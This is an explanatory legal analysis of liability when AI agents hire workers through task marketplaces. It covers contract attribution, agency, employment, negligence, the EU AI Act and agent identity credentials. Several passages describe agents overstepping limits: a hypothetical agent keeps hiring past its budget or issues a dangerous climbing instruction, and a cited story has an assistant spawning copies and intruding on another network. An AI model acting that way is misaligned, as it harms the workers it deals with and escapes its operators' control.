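A court can force a company to keep logs. Krook cites the *New York Times* lawsuit against Microsoft and OpenAI, in which a judge ordered OpenAI to preserve chat records. But that was a copyright case, and OpenAI was one of the defendants. An email from an injured worker does not bind a company the way a court order does.

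### Incident reports under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, including serious harm to someone's health. They must normally report within 15 days of learning of the incident, or ten if someone has died. The report goes to the authority in the member state where the incident happened, so a fall in a New York warehouse would not trigger this duty.

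High-risk systems include those intended for recruiting people or evaluating their work. An agent built to hire and check workers would probably qualify. A general-purpose assistant that hires someone might not, because the provider may not have intended that use. An operator who gives a general-purpose assistant a high-risk purpose can take on the provider's duties.

These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed the high-risk requirements for uses such as recruitment until 2 December 2027. So a provider will probably not have to report an accident involving a hiring agent as a high-risk incident before that date.

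Under a separate duty, in force since 2 August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A broken ankle could arguably count as serious harm to health, but the developer would have to know about the fall and see a link between it and the model. A worker hurt in the EU therefore has another reason to write to the developer and say plainly what the agent told her to do and how she was injured.

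## Deciding who is liable for what the agent did

Even if the woman in the invented case finds the operator, the marketplace and the developer of the agent's software, she still has to show why any of them owes her $360 or the cost of a broken ankle. All three can say, perhaps truthfully, that they never chose her, read her messages or looked at her photographs.

Her pay claim depends mainly on contract law, so she has to show who she made the contract with. The ankle claim depends mainly on *tort*, the law of civil wrongs such as carelessness, which can apply to people who never made a contract with her.

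### Whose contract it is

American legislators dealt with contracts made by software long before AI agents could hire people through task marketplaces. According to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, an analysis by the law firm Proskauer, every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999. The act defines an "electronic agent" as a program that starts or responds to a transaction without a person reviewing what it does. Under Maine's version, an individual can make a contract with such a program by doing something that she is free to refuse and has reason to know will make the program complete the deal. A worker who uploads photographs to a listing that promises $90 for them comes close to that description.

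The act attributes what the program does to the person using it. The official comments give the example of a company computer that automatically orders goods when it receives certain inventory data. The order is the company's own, just as if an employee had typed it. Anyone relying on this rule still has to prove who was using the program. Access codes, security keys and earlier dealings between the parties can all be evidence of this, so the six payments in the invented case would help.

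The invented worker lives in New York, the only state that hasn't adopted the uniform act. New York's own statute on electronic signatures doesn't mention electronic agents, so she would also rely on the federal E-SIGN Act. That act protects a contract made through an electronic agent if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound", but it doesn't define when an action is attributable. Proskauer suggests that a New York court might look to the uniform act for guidance. The court probably would, because otherwise an operator could keep the photographs and claim that nobody had agreed to pay for them.

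In the other 49 states, the uniform act also lets a worker cancel a deal if she makes a mistake, such as typing $9 instead of $90 as her price, and the agent gives her no chance to correct it. She must tell the other side promptly, return anything she received and not have benefited from it. The parties can't agree to waive this right. An operator whose agent types the wrong price has no such right and must rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which is usually harder to use.

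The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. It is a template for national laws and binds nobody until a legislature enacts it. Under the Model Law (UNCITRAL, 2025), the parties can agree in advance how to attribute the system's acts, for example by accepting a platform's rules. If they haven't agreed, an act is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose. According to the accompanying guide, this means the person with the strongest link to the act, and a court might consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited, among other things. That person doesn't need to have known about each step the software took.

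These factors can point to different people. When a freelance programmer runs an agent for a client, the programmer deploys and controls it while the client gets the photographs. The model law leaves the ordinary law of agency in place, so a court could attribute the posting to the programmer. Because the programmer was acting for the client, the court could then hold the client to it too.

A marketplace could avoid much of this argument by stating in its terms that whatever an agent does through an account counts as the account holder's act. The European Law Institute's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* comes from a joint project with UNCITRAL to draft terms that businesses and online marketplaces could adopt without waiting for legislation.

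The worker could prove that the operator made the contract and still lose the case if the photographs really did fail a condition in the listing.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers could claim the reduced fare up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. According to another page on the same site, the policy didn't apply once the trip was over. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied within the 90 days but didn't get the reduced fare.

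In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, said this in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. He awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

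The decision is narrower than its reputation suggests. Rivers found *negligent misrepresentation*, which requires a duty of care, a false or misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance on it and a resulting loss. He didn't have to decide whose chatbot it was, because it was on Air Canada's own site. His tribunal handles small claims in British Columbia, and courts elsewhere don't have to follow its decisions. *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (Hedley, 2024), a message to a legal mailing list, calls it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. A judge deciding a $360 claim might still find it persuasive.

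The case most helps a worker who relied on something an agent told her. If an agent wrongly tells her that the warehouse has agreed to her visit, and she pays for a wasted trip, she can make the same argument as Moffatt. Rivers also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. But an agent's messages appear on the marketplace's site rather than the operator's, so she would first have to prove whose agent sent them.

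### When the principal is hidden

In agency law, a *principal* is the party for whom someone else acts. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) describes agency as a relationship between two persons in which one agrees to act on the other's behalf and under the other's control. The full Restatement summarizes American case law, and courts often follow it although it isn't a statute.

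If a human go-between has authority to make a contract, the contract binds the principal. Open Casebook's *Undisclosed Principal* (2025) explains that it may also bind the go-between, depending on what the other side knew. The listings in this table are invented.

| Listing | The principal is | Does the contract also bind Ann Lee? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Posted by Ann Lee for Harbor Tools Ltd" | Disclosed | Usually not |
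| "Posted by Ann Lee for a client" | Unidentified | Usually |
| "Posted by Ann Lee" | Undisclosed | Yes, unless the parties agreed otherwise |

In the last case, the worker thought she was dealing with Ann Lee, so it's fair to let her hold Ann Lee to the deal. She can also sue Harbor Tools once she finds out about it. Dempster's *The Undisclosed Principal Doctrine* calls this rule anomalous because it lets someone sue or be sued on a contract when the other side didn't know he existed. The rule helps the worker by giving her two possible defendants, although she can collect the debt only once.

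If the go-between is software, the worker can sue only one party for her pay. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an anonymous paper submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, notes that human agents are also personally liable for their own torts, so she loses a second defendant for her ankle injury too.

Having a human go-between to sue matters little if the operator is solvent and easy to find. If he is hiding, a go-between such as Ann Lee would be valuable to the worker, who could sue her and leave her to recover the money from the operator. Ann Lee would then have a good reason to reveal his name, whereas an AI agent has nothing to lose by keeping it secret.

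Instead of applying these three categories to software, a court might treat an operator who posts through an agent called "AnalogLabor" like someone who signs a contract under a false name. The operator would then be a party to the contract himself, so the worker would still have to find him but wouldn't have to prove that he had authorized anyone.

She should therefore check whether a person or company also stands between her and the client. *Agents Aren't Agents* imagines a literary agency, LitAI, that uses AI agents to pitch authors' manuscripts to publishers, and concludes that LitAI would be the legal agent and would have to take full responsibility for what its software did. If a company used AI agents to run errands for its clients and hired her without naming the client, the contract would normally bind the company as well as the client.

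### Whether she was somebody's employee

Mixon asked who employs the person who breaks an ankle in the warehouse. Possibly nobody does, but employee status is worth arguing for. In New York, an employee can usually claim her unpaid wages plus an equal amount in damages. For the four unpaid tasks, that would be $720, which is also the most she could get under the freelance law, but she wouldn't have to meet that law's $800 threshold. Employee status could also give her workers' compensation for the ankle.

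The Restatement's test for employment is whether the hirer controls, or has the right to control, the manner and means of the work. Exact instructions are evidence of that control when they cover how the work is done, not just the result. JURIST's argument that agents strengthen the case for employment, because a machine that can't make exceptions specifies tasks unusually exactly, is therefore only partly right. "Ten photographs, at least 3,000 pixels wide" specifies a result, as any customer of a freelance photographer might. "Enter by the north door at nine, photograph the machines from left to right, and message me after each one" controls how the photographer works. A worker who wants to prove employment has reason to save messages like that one.

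Federal minimum wage law uses a broader test, based on whether a worker depends economically on the hirer or is in business for herself. A 2024 US Labor Department rule lists six main factors without fixed weights. In May 2025 the department stopped applying that analysis in its own investigations, although the rule remained in effect for private lawsuits. In February 2026 it proposed a new rule that would give the most weight to two factors, control over the work and the worker's opportunity for profit or loss.

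The two factors could conflict for someone hired by an agent. She chooses her hours and can refuse any task, which suggests she is a contractor, but she can do little to increase her profit on a fixed $90 errand, which suggests she is an employee. Under the proposal, other factors such as skill and the permanence of the relationship would then matter more, and a relationship of ten errands in 60 days doesn't look permanent. A court can still read the statute differently from the department.

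In *Uber v Aslam* (2021), the UK Supreme Court held that the Uber drivers in the case were "workers", a category in British law between employee and independent contractor, with a right to the minimum wage and paid holiday. The court based its decision on how Uber ran its service rather than on the written contracts. Uber set the fares and the terms, penalised drivers who turned down too many trips, used passengers' ratings to manage drivers and limited their contact with passengers. JURIST notes that courts elsewhere have disagreed. An appeals court in Amsterdam reached the opposite conclusion about similar drivers in January 2026, and France's top court changed its position in July 2025 after Uber altered its app.

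On a marketplace for agents, the kind of control that Uber had is split between the operator and the marketplace. The operator's agent sets the price, writes the instructions and checks the work. The marketplace decides who may use the site, holds the money and handles disputes. Each can argue that the other is in control. The presumption of employment in the EU's Platform Work Directive covers the worker's relationship with the platform. Elsewhere, a worker may have to argue that the operator and the marketplace were her joint employers. Courts sometimes accept this argument, but it makes a small claim much more complicated.

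### The operator and the ankle

If the worker is a contractor, she will probably have to prove that the operator was negligent, meaning that he failed to take reasonable care and this caused her injury. This is harder than proving the debt. People who hire a contractor are generally not liable for the condition of a building that someone else runs. The operator will say she should sue the warehouse company, and he will usually be right if she tripped on an ordinary broken floor.

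Her claim is stronger if he knew about the danger and didn't warn her, or if the agent's instructions created it. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz expects courts to ask whether a business took reasonable care in choosing an AI vendor, testing the agent, monitoring its output, keeping human oversight and responding to incidents. It also expects the standard to change quickly, so leaving an agent largely unsupervised may seem reasonable today but could later count as negligent.

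The worker's photographs might show what the operator knew. Suppose that in the invented case, a picture from her eighth task shows the loose cable she trips over on her tenth, and that the agent received and checked the picture. If a human assistant had done so, the law would normally treat the assistant's knowledge as the operator's. It is unsettled whether the law also treats the operator as knowing what is in a file that only software has processed. UNCITRAL considered a rule on the user's state of mind, which might have been inferred from the system's design and the circumstances in which he used it, but decided to leave the matter to judges.

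The photograph could also hurt her case, because it suggests that she had already seen the cable. In New York this wouldn't end her claim, but a jury could reduce her compensation by her share of the blame.

### Instructions the operator did not foresee

An operator might admit that the agent was his but still use the gap that JURIST describes to argue that he shouldn't be liable for instructions he couldn't have predicted.

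The argument is weak against a claim for pay. Suppose the operator in the example had given the agent a budget of $600. The first six tasks cost $540, and the seventh took the total to $630, but the agent went on hiring. The operator says he never authorised the last four tasks. If he had used a human go-between and stayed hidden, under the Restatement he could not rely on a private limit that the worker had no reason to suspect. It's hard to see why using software should put him in a better position. Under UNCITRAL's model law, too, a surprising result is not in itself a reason to deny that the act was his.

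The operator would be in an even worse position if he knew about the extra photographs and used them anyway. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz points to the doctrine of *ratification*, under which someone who knowingly accepts the benefits of an unauthorised act can become bound by it. If he sent his client a report containing those pictures, the report would be very good evidence of ratification.

The model law lets countries adopt an exception for unexpected automated acts. The other side can't rely on such an act if the user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. A worker offered $90 for a set of photographs has no reason to suspect an error, but a worker offered $9,000 for the same set should probably ask whether the offer is a mistake. Proskauer discusses a tool that spends £250 on running shoes although its user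 set a limit of $100. The purchase may still bind the user, who would then have to try to recover the money from the developer.

The operator's argument is better when the claim is for negligence, because he is liable only for the kinds of harm he should have foreseen. But he can be liable without foreseeing the exact sequence of events, and anyone who sends a stranger round a warehouse can foresee that she might fall. If the agent tells her to climb the shelving to reach a serial number, the operator can say he never imagined such an instruction. She can answer that he chose software that finds its own methods, so he should have expected some of them to be dangerous. Her answer is persuasive if he set no limits on the agent. If he had forbidden risky instructions and tested the agent, a court might well decide that he had taken reasonable care.

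An employer is liable for torts that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. In *Employed Algorithms*, Diamantis (2022) argues that some companies are automating their work partly to escape this liability. He would treat an algorithm as an employee if a corporation has substantial control over it and benefits substantially from it, so liability would not depend on the operator's foresight.

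The shelving case would then depend on whether a human supervisor would have been careless to give the same instruction. The operator also could not easily argue that the agent had acted outside its job. Under the Restatement, an employee leaves the scope of the job only by doing something not meant to serve the employer at all, and the agent was still trying to get the operator's photographs.

The proposal is attractive for companies, but it isn't the law, and many operators are individuals. It would also be harsh on someone whose code editor hired strangers without his knowledge, since he had little control over the hiring. And if the worker tripped on a cable that no careful supervisor would have noticed, she would recover nothing even if the agent were treated as an employee.

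California has taken a smaller step with AB 316, which since 1 January 2026 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a case by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, so an operator could make most of the argument above in different words. The worker in the invented accident couldn't count on this law anyway, because the accident happened in New York.

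### The marketplace

The marketplace will probably argue that it only introduced the two parties. Workers usually accept terms saying so when they sign up, and those terms often require arbitration instead of a court case.

The worker's best argument for recovering the $360 is that the marketplace broke its own agreement with her. It did so if it held the money in escrow, promised to release it to her two days after the deadline unless somebody objected, and then returned it to the requester though nobody had. She can make this claim without proving anything about the operator, but she needs a copy of the terms in force at the time and some proof that the money was in escrow. If the requester never deposited it, or opened a dispute in time, little of this claim remains.

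The ankle claim is much weaker. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US law, protects websites from being held liable as publishers of what their users post, so it would probably defeat a claim that the marketplace should have removed a dangerous listing. The law doesn't cover everything a marketplace does. In 2019, for example, a federal appeals court held that it didn't protect rental sites from a city's rules on the bookings they processed. Even if section 230 didn't apply, the worker would have to show that the marketplace owed her a duty to check the task. Earlier complaints about the same account or warehouse would help, especially if the marketplace had ignored them.

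If the marketplace itself supplied the hiring agent, it would be a company acting for a client it hadn't named, like Ann Lee in the second row of the table, and the contract might bind the marketplace. The worker would then have a second defendant, which she doesn't have when the only go-between is software.

### Mobley v. Workday

A case about job applications shows how a software company can become a legal agent. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at employers that used Workday's screening tools, and says all of them rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday, not the employers, for discrimination based on race, age and disability.

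In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case go forward on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent because they had delegated part of their hiring to it. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed other applicants over 40 to join the age claim. Neither preliminary ruling decided whether Workday's software had discriminated against anyone.

Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz concludes that an AI vendor can face direct liability alongside the company that uses its tool. That would help a worker if an agent rejected her because of her age and she could identify the vendor but not the operator. But the theory has two limits for her. First, the discrimination laws in the Workday case expressly cover an employer's agents, which ordinary contract law does not, and they mostly protect employees and job applicants. Second, the employers had bought Workday's product to screen people. The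 developer of a general-purpose model may not know that anyone is hiring with it, and has not clearly agreed to do that for the operator.

### The developer

The developer never promised to pay the worker, so she has almost no contract claim against it. She won't recover the $360 through product liability either, since that generally covers injury and property damage but not unpaid debts.

Product liability law might cover the worker's ankle injury. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz describes two theories that could apply. In a design claim, the worker would argue that the software lacked reasonable safeguards, such as human approval for risky instructions, and that a safer design was feasible. In a failure-to-warn claim, she would argue that the developer didn't tell operators about known dangers. American courts haven't settled whether software counts as a product, although in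 May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the chatbot app Character.AI to proceed. In the EU, a new product liability directive expressly includes software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

Causation is hard to prove in the invented case. If the worker tripped on a cable while following a sensible instruction, a better-designed agent would have sent her to the same place and she would still have fallen. If the agent told her to climb the shelving, she has a real argument, but she would probably need the developer's logs and an expert to explain them. A law firm might take such a case for a permanent injury, but not for an ankle injury that healed in eight weeks.

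Proskauer says a developer would be more exposed to liability if it programmed an agent to put the developer's interests ahead of the user's, for instance by steering purchases to a preferred seller. If an agent chose a marketplace with no escrow because the developer earned a commission there, it would be harder to treat the hiring as purely the operator's act.

Developers' terms often disclaim liability and require operators to cover claims that result from using the product. The worker never agreed to those terms, so they don't stop her from suing. They may help her, because a developer she sues has a financial reason to bring the operator into the case.

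### Comparing the defendants

In the invented case, the claims compare as follows.

| Claim | Evidence she needs | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operator, $360 | Listings, acceptances, original photographs, and records tying both display names to him | He may be impossible to find, or the photographs may have failed a stated condition |
| Operator, ankle | Medical records, the agent's instructions, and proof that he knew or should have known of the danger | Somebody else runs the building |
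| Marketplace, $360 | The terms on the day, and proof that it held the money and should have released it | The money may never have been in escrow |
| Marketplace, ankle | Medical records, and earlier warnings that it ignored | It may have had no duty to check the task, and section 230 may protect it |
| Developer, $360 | A promise by the developer to pay her | There almost certainly isn't one |
| Developer, ankle | Medical records, logs, and expert evidence of a safer design that would have prevented the fall | The software may have had nothing to do with the fall |

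To recover the $360, she should start with the marketplace if it was holding the money, and otherwise with the operator. For the ankle injury, the best defendant is probably the warehouse company, which isn't in the table because it had no part in hiring her. The company controlled the floor, she knows where to find it, and it is likely to have insurance. She would need to show that the company created the hazard, or that it knew or should have known about the hazard and didn't fix it. The company may argue that she had no permission to be there, which is another reason to keep any message in which the agent told her she did.

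Suing the warehouse might also lead her to the operator, because the warehouse company can try to make him pay part of the compensation and has more money than she does to spend on finding him. In New York, it also has a reason to argue that he was mostly to blame, because a defendant with half the fault or less normally pays only its own share of the compensation for pain and suffering. If a jury put 60% of the fault on the operator, she might collect only 40% of that compensation from the warehouse. But the court leaves his fault out of the calculation if she proves that she tried diligently to bring him into the case and couldn't, so it would help her to keep every unanswered letter from her search.

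## What an agent should disclose about the party behind it

The woman in the invented case could have skipped most of her search if the ten postings had said who was hiring her. They would have needed to give more than a name, because an operator called John Smith with no address is about as hard to sue as "AnalogLabor".

### The minimum a worker could use

A useful posting would give a worker seven things before she accepts the task.

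| What the posting gives | What she can do with it |
| --- | --- |
| The legal name of the responsible party | Name a defendant in court, or an employer on a compensation form |
| Its country, and an address for legal papers | Find out which court or agency can act, and deliver the claim |
| A human contact who can overrule the agent | Get rejected photographs looked at again, or a dangerous instruction withdrawn |
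| The capacity in which the party acts | Learn whether there is also a client she could claim against |
| Who holds the money | Know whom to ask for her pay if the requester goes silent |
| Any accident or liability insurance | Tell the insurer about an injury |
| A lasting record of the task | Prove what the agent asked for and what she sent |

The contact has to be a person with the power to decide complaints. An address where a second AI agent answers them would not count, and neither would an assistant who can only forward them. If the operator works alone, the operator is the contact.

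Capacity means whether the named party is hiring for itself or for somebody else. A firm that hires for an unnamed client is usually itself bound by the contract, so a worker can reasonably accept "for a client" as an answer from a firm with an office and some money, but she should be warier of it from a company registered last week.

For insurance, the honest answer will often be "none". That is still worth knowing before she walks into a warehouse.

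The marketplace and the operator would each have to keep part of the task record. The marketplace should keep the listing and any edits, the messages, the acceptance, the worker's files, the reason for any rejection and the payments, all under an identifier that stays the same when the display name changes. The operator should keep the agent's own log. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats such logs as a basic control, covering what each agent did, what it passed to other agents and what it produced along the way. The framework also calls for lasting IDs that distinguish one running copy of an agent from another and link each copy to its principal. If an agent told the worker to climb the shelving, the log could show whether the operator had asked for that or the software had generated the instruction itself.

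New York generally allows six years to sue over a contract and three over an injury. A marketplace that deleted its records after 90 days would destroy evidence she might still need, while keeping them for six years would cover both claims.

### Honest labels

Better labels would be the easiest reform. Mehta and Deshkumar want marketplaces to require accurate human-or-agent labels and to show whether each posting came through the website or a software channel. RentAHuman could show the channel without relying on what posters report, because in February its servers were already assigning identifiers that began with "agent", "apikey" or "user".

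Even a perfect label would not provide any of the seven items in the table. It would warn the worker that a human may not read her messages, so she would have good reason to ask for a human contact before she starts.

The two researchers also propose that a person should have to approve any posting above certain limits on price, number of places or type of task. An operator who had approved the warehouse job could hardly deny knowing about it later. But South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, warn of "prompt fatigue", in which people who get too many requests for permission grant them without reading. Requiring approval for every $5 errand would therefore be worse than requiring it only for unusual jobs.

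The escrow lock that Mehta and Deshkumar suggest would let the agent truthfully state in the posting that the requester can't withdraw the money before somebody has judged the work.

### Being told that it is an AI

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn, no later than the first interaction, that they are dealing with an AI. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, and the EU did not delay it when it postponed the rules for high-risk systems.

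The Act's transparency duties seem to cover a worker who exchanges messages with an agent, but they may not cover one who only reads a listing the agent wrote, because she hasn't clearly interacted with it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) reads the duties more broadly, as covering everyone whose rights or interests an agent's actions affect, but acknowledges that finding and notifying all of them is a hard engineering problem.

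The Act makes an exception where the use of AI is obvious to a reasonably observant person. A developer would have a weak case for claiming this exception based on the name of the website RentAHuman, because nearly every posting there in February was labelled "human".

Article 50's larger shortcoming is that it doesn't require anyone to name the operator. The worker learns that she is dealing with software, but not whose it is. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests adding an identifier for the particular agent to such notices. That would be an easy improvement if someone could look up the operator from the identifier.

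California's bot law has a similar gap. It forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of a message and bring about a sale of goods or services. A worker could argue that the law protects her because she sells her services, but an operator can comply by disclosing that the bot is a bot, without saying who operates it.

### What agents disclose now

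*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 widely used agent products, most of which do not tell end users or third parties by default that they are AI. A worker hired by an agent is a third party, so with most of these products she would be told she was dealing with software only if the operator had turned on a notice or written one.

The index covers large commercial products and leaves out the home-made agents that hobbyists connect to a task marketplace, which are unlikely to disclose more. The index reports no public information for 135 of its 240 safety-related fields, so even a worker who knows which product hired her may learn little about its safeguards.

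Developers also publish rules for how their models should behave. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says that Claude should never deny being an AI to someone who asks directly and sincerely. When Claude deals with people on someone else's behalf, it should be honest and considerate toward them but not represent their interests. But the constitution lets businesses that build on Claude tell it to keep some information confidential. An operator could probably instruct such an agent not to reveal the operator's name. The agent could then decline to answer the worker's question but should not invent a company.

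Such rules help a worker somewhat, since an honest answer like "I can't tell you who I work for" lets her turn down the job. But the constitution describes how Anthropic wants its model to behave, and the model may not always behave that way. The worker also can't sue the operator for breaking the constitution, because Anthropic wrote it for its own product.

### How an agent credential works

An *agent credential* is a digital record that ties an agent to an identified person or company in a way that others can check. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID for each instance of an AI system, which is roughly one user's session with it. The paper compares this ID to an aircraft's tail number, which leads an investigator to the history of that particular plane. It lists crowdwork platforms among the services that might require IDs, because an agent that can persuade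 people to act for it can do much more in the world.

The ID has two parts, a unique string and attached information, such as the name of the company running the system or a list of past incidents. It can also link an agent to any others it has created. If an operator's agent had started ten smaller agents and each had posted one of the ten warehouse tasks, the worker could use those links to show that the tasks had a common origin, which the worker must do to reach the $800 threshold in New York's freelance law.

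South and colleagues add the connection to a human being. They build on the technology behind "log in with" buttons, which lets one website rely on another to confirm who somebody is. Suppose that an invented company, Quillmoor Valuations LLC, was behind the warehouse tasks. Its credential would work like this:

1. **Issue.** Quillmoor's manager logs in to an identity provider, a company that vouches for who people are, and registers the agent there. One digital token now describes her and another describes the agent. She then signs a *delegation token*, which says that this agent may post photography tasks on this marketplace, for up to $100 each and $600 in total, until the end of the month.
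2. **Show.** The agent sends the tokens to the marketplace with each posting.
3. **Check.** The marketplace confirms that the signatures are genuine, that the delegation token refers to the other two and has not expired, and that the task is within the limits. It can then tell the worker that the agent acts for Quillmoor.
4. **Revoke.** If the agent misbehaves or someone steals its tokens, the manager cancels the delegation, and the next check fails.

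Spending limits would help the worker too. Under this limit, the marketplace would refuse to post the seventh $90 task. She would lose the chance of more work, but she wouldn't do four more tasks before learning that the agent had exceeded its budget.

Revoking an agent's authority should stop only new tasks. If it also cancelled tasks that workers had already accepted, an operator could avoid paying by revoking the authority just before payment was due. The marketplace should also keep the revoked credential in the task record, because the worker will need it in a dispute.

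RentAHuman's keys for requester accounts are much cruder. *AI Identity* (2026) criticises giving agents broad, unchanging keys because such keys destroy the accountability that more careful systems provide. It describes a safer arrangement, in which a digital vault keeps the key and gives the agent only a reference to it. A thief who copied the reference would not have the key, and the owner could cancel the reference at any time.

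Tracing a job back to the person behind it is harder when agents hire other agents. If Quillmoor's agent passed the job to a second agent, which passed it to a third, the marketplace would have to check every step back to the manager. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed standard, would require that check and forbid each agent to pass on more authority than it has. But according to *AI Identity*, no standard ready for everyday use can trace such a chain back to the human in a way that every service along it can verify. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged that agent identity systems were at an early stage and that it was too soon to know whether they would work on a large scale.

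### Where a credential fails

A valid signature proves that someone used the right key, but the key could have been stolen. Chan and colleagues warn that heavy reliance on IDs could lead to false accusations against innocent users who lack the expertise to show what went wrong, and say that an ID should probably not be the only evidence in an investigation. A worker who has been shown a valid credential should still save her messages and payment references. If the account holder says that somebody hacked him, these records may show whether he received the photographs.

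A genuine credential can also be almost useless to a worker. South and colleagues would allow the human's part of the credential to be based on something as simple as an email account. That may be enough for letting an agent read a calendar, but a worker can't serve court papers on a throwaway email address. A marketplace that displays the word "verified" should say what it verified, for example "company found in the Delaware register" or "email address only".

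The company named in an agent's credential may be a shell. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *How to Count AIs* that many American states let people form a limited liability company without disclosing who owns it. A credential can be accurate and still name a company with $50 in the bank and no disclosed owner.

An operator with a good credential might also rent it out. Chan and colleagues expect some lending of IDs, but they think the risk to the lender's reputation will discourage it. A marketplace could discourage it further by holding account holders responsible for every task posted through their accounts. Someone who rents out his account for $20 a month would then lose 18 months of that income to a single $360 claim.

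Some operators run an agent on their own computers, with no company in between to issue an ID. For them, Chan and colleagues suggest an automated service modelled on Let's Encrypt, which gives websites free security certificates. But those certificates show only that the holder controls a web address. A worker needs to know who the holder is, and that usually requires an identity document or a company register.

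An even easier way for an operator to cheat is to have his agent post through the ordinary website as if it were a person, without showing a credential. A marketplace would therefore protect workers better by identifying every requester than by demanding credentials only from agents. This would also be simpler, because the marketplace could do it today without waiting for anyone to agree on a standard. Agent credentials would help most where there is no marketplace to check who is hiring, such as when an agent emails a photographer directly.

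### Payment networks and standards bodies

Payment companies have a strong reason to work on this, because a shop that sells to an agent wants to know that a real customer authorised the purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, has the customer sign a record of what the agent may buy. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol followed in October and lets shops distinguish approved agents from malicious bots. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology started an initiative on standards for AI agents, including how to identify them.

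These systems protect shops and cardholders. A task marketplace is in the shop's position, so it would receive the proof that a cardholder had authorised the agent. The worker would benefit only if the marketplace shared what it had learned with her, or at least kept a record of it for her.

### Registration and "How to Count AIs"

A public register would be the strongest form of disclosure. Leibo and colleagues suggest that an agent could become addressable by registering with a trusted authority, much as companies already do. They also consider a cryptographic address. A worker could send a demand to one, but she couldn't collect $360 from it unless it held money that a court could reach.

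Arbel and colleagues make the most detailed proposal, which begins with a story set in 2030. A man lets an AI assistant speed up his home internet, and the assistant starts 17 copies of itself and brings in agents built on other companies' models. Three months later, two FBI agents come to his door because his network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the software no longer exists, and nobody can tell which agent made the decision or for whom.

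The paper identifies two problems in the story. *Thin identity* means tying each AI action to a human who can be held responsible. *Thick identity* means telling AI agents apart as lasting units with consistent goals, so that the law can reward or punish the agents themselves. The paper argues that thin identity is not enough, because even a careful owner can't predict or watch everything an agent does.

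A worker with an unpaid claim mostly needs thin identity, which links an agent to its operator. If 17 copies of an agent all lead to the same operator, she doesn't have to settle whether they are one actor or 17. Thick identity, which would make an agent keep the same identity over time, might help the next worker because a bad reputation could follow the agent.

To solve both problems, the article proposes an "Algorithmic Corporation", or *A-corp*, a new kind of company that humans own and AI agents run. It could hold property, make contracts and be a defendant in court. An agent would have to present a secure digital certificate to act for the A-corp, and the agent in charge could give others narrower permissions, such as permission to spend up to $100. A public register would list each A-corp, its owners and the keys for checking its certificates. The article also proposes eventually making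 registration compulsory for agents that take significant actions in public, because some platforms prefer not to ask who their customers are.

An A-corp would give a worker a name to put on the claim form. It also couldn't argue that one of its agents had acted without authority, because the law would treat everything done with its certificate as its own act.

But it could also leave her worse off. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, so an owner would normally lose only what he had put into the A-corp. An individual who sets an agent to work today can owe her the $360 personally. If he could run the agent through an A-corp holding $50, she would find him more easily but collect less. Courts can sometimes make owners pay when a company was a sham or had far too little money, but arguing that would cost much more than $360. Arbel and colleagues say they would accept unlimited liability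 if experience showed a need for it. For small debts to workers, it would make more sense to have unlimited liability from the start.

They would also require businesses and platforms to check an agent's certificate, and suggest that those that don't might share liability for the harm. A marketplace that let an unregistered agent post a job could then owe the worker her pay. Such a law should exempt workers from this requirement, since they also do business with the agent and could otherwise be liable for failing to check its cryptographic signature.

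The article is unclear about whether a worker could look up the owner. It says that A-corps would publicly tie an AI's actions to known humans. Elsewhere it compares the certificate to a credit card, where the shop sees that the card is valid and the bank keeps the cardholder's identity private unless a legal process forces it to disclose more. If the worker needed a court order to learn the owner's name, she could still sue the company, but reaching the owner behind it would be as expensive as before.

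No country has created A-corps. Wyoming and Tennessee recognise companies that software can partly govern, and according to the A-corp proposal, A-corps are only a modest conceptual step from these. The proposal also includes a lighter version that would apply only to risky fields, such as finance and healthcare, or to industries where one side knows far more than the other, which describes task marketplaces quite well.

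### A rule that protects buyers

The EU already requires some online marketplaces to find out who is behind an account. Under Article 30 of the Digital Services Act, a platform where consumers buy from businesses must collect each trader's name, address, telephone number, email address, payment account details and a copy of an identity document or its electronic equivalent. Traders listed in a public register must also give their registration number. The platform must use its best efforts to check this information and must show buyers the trader's name, contact details and any registration number.

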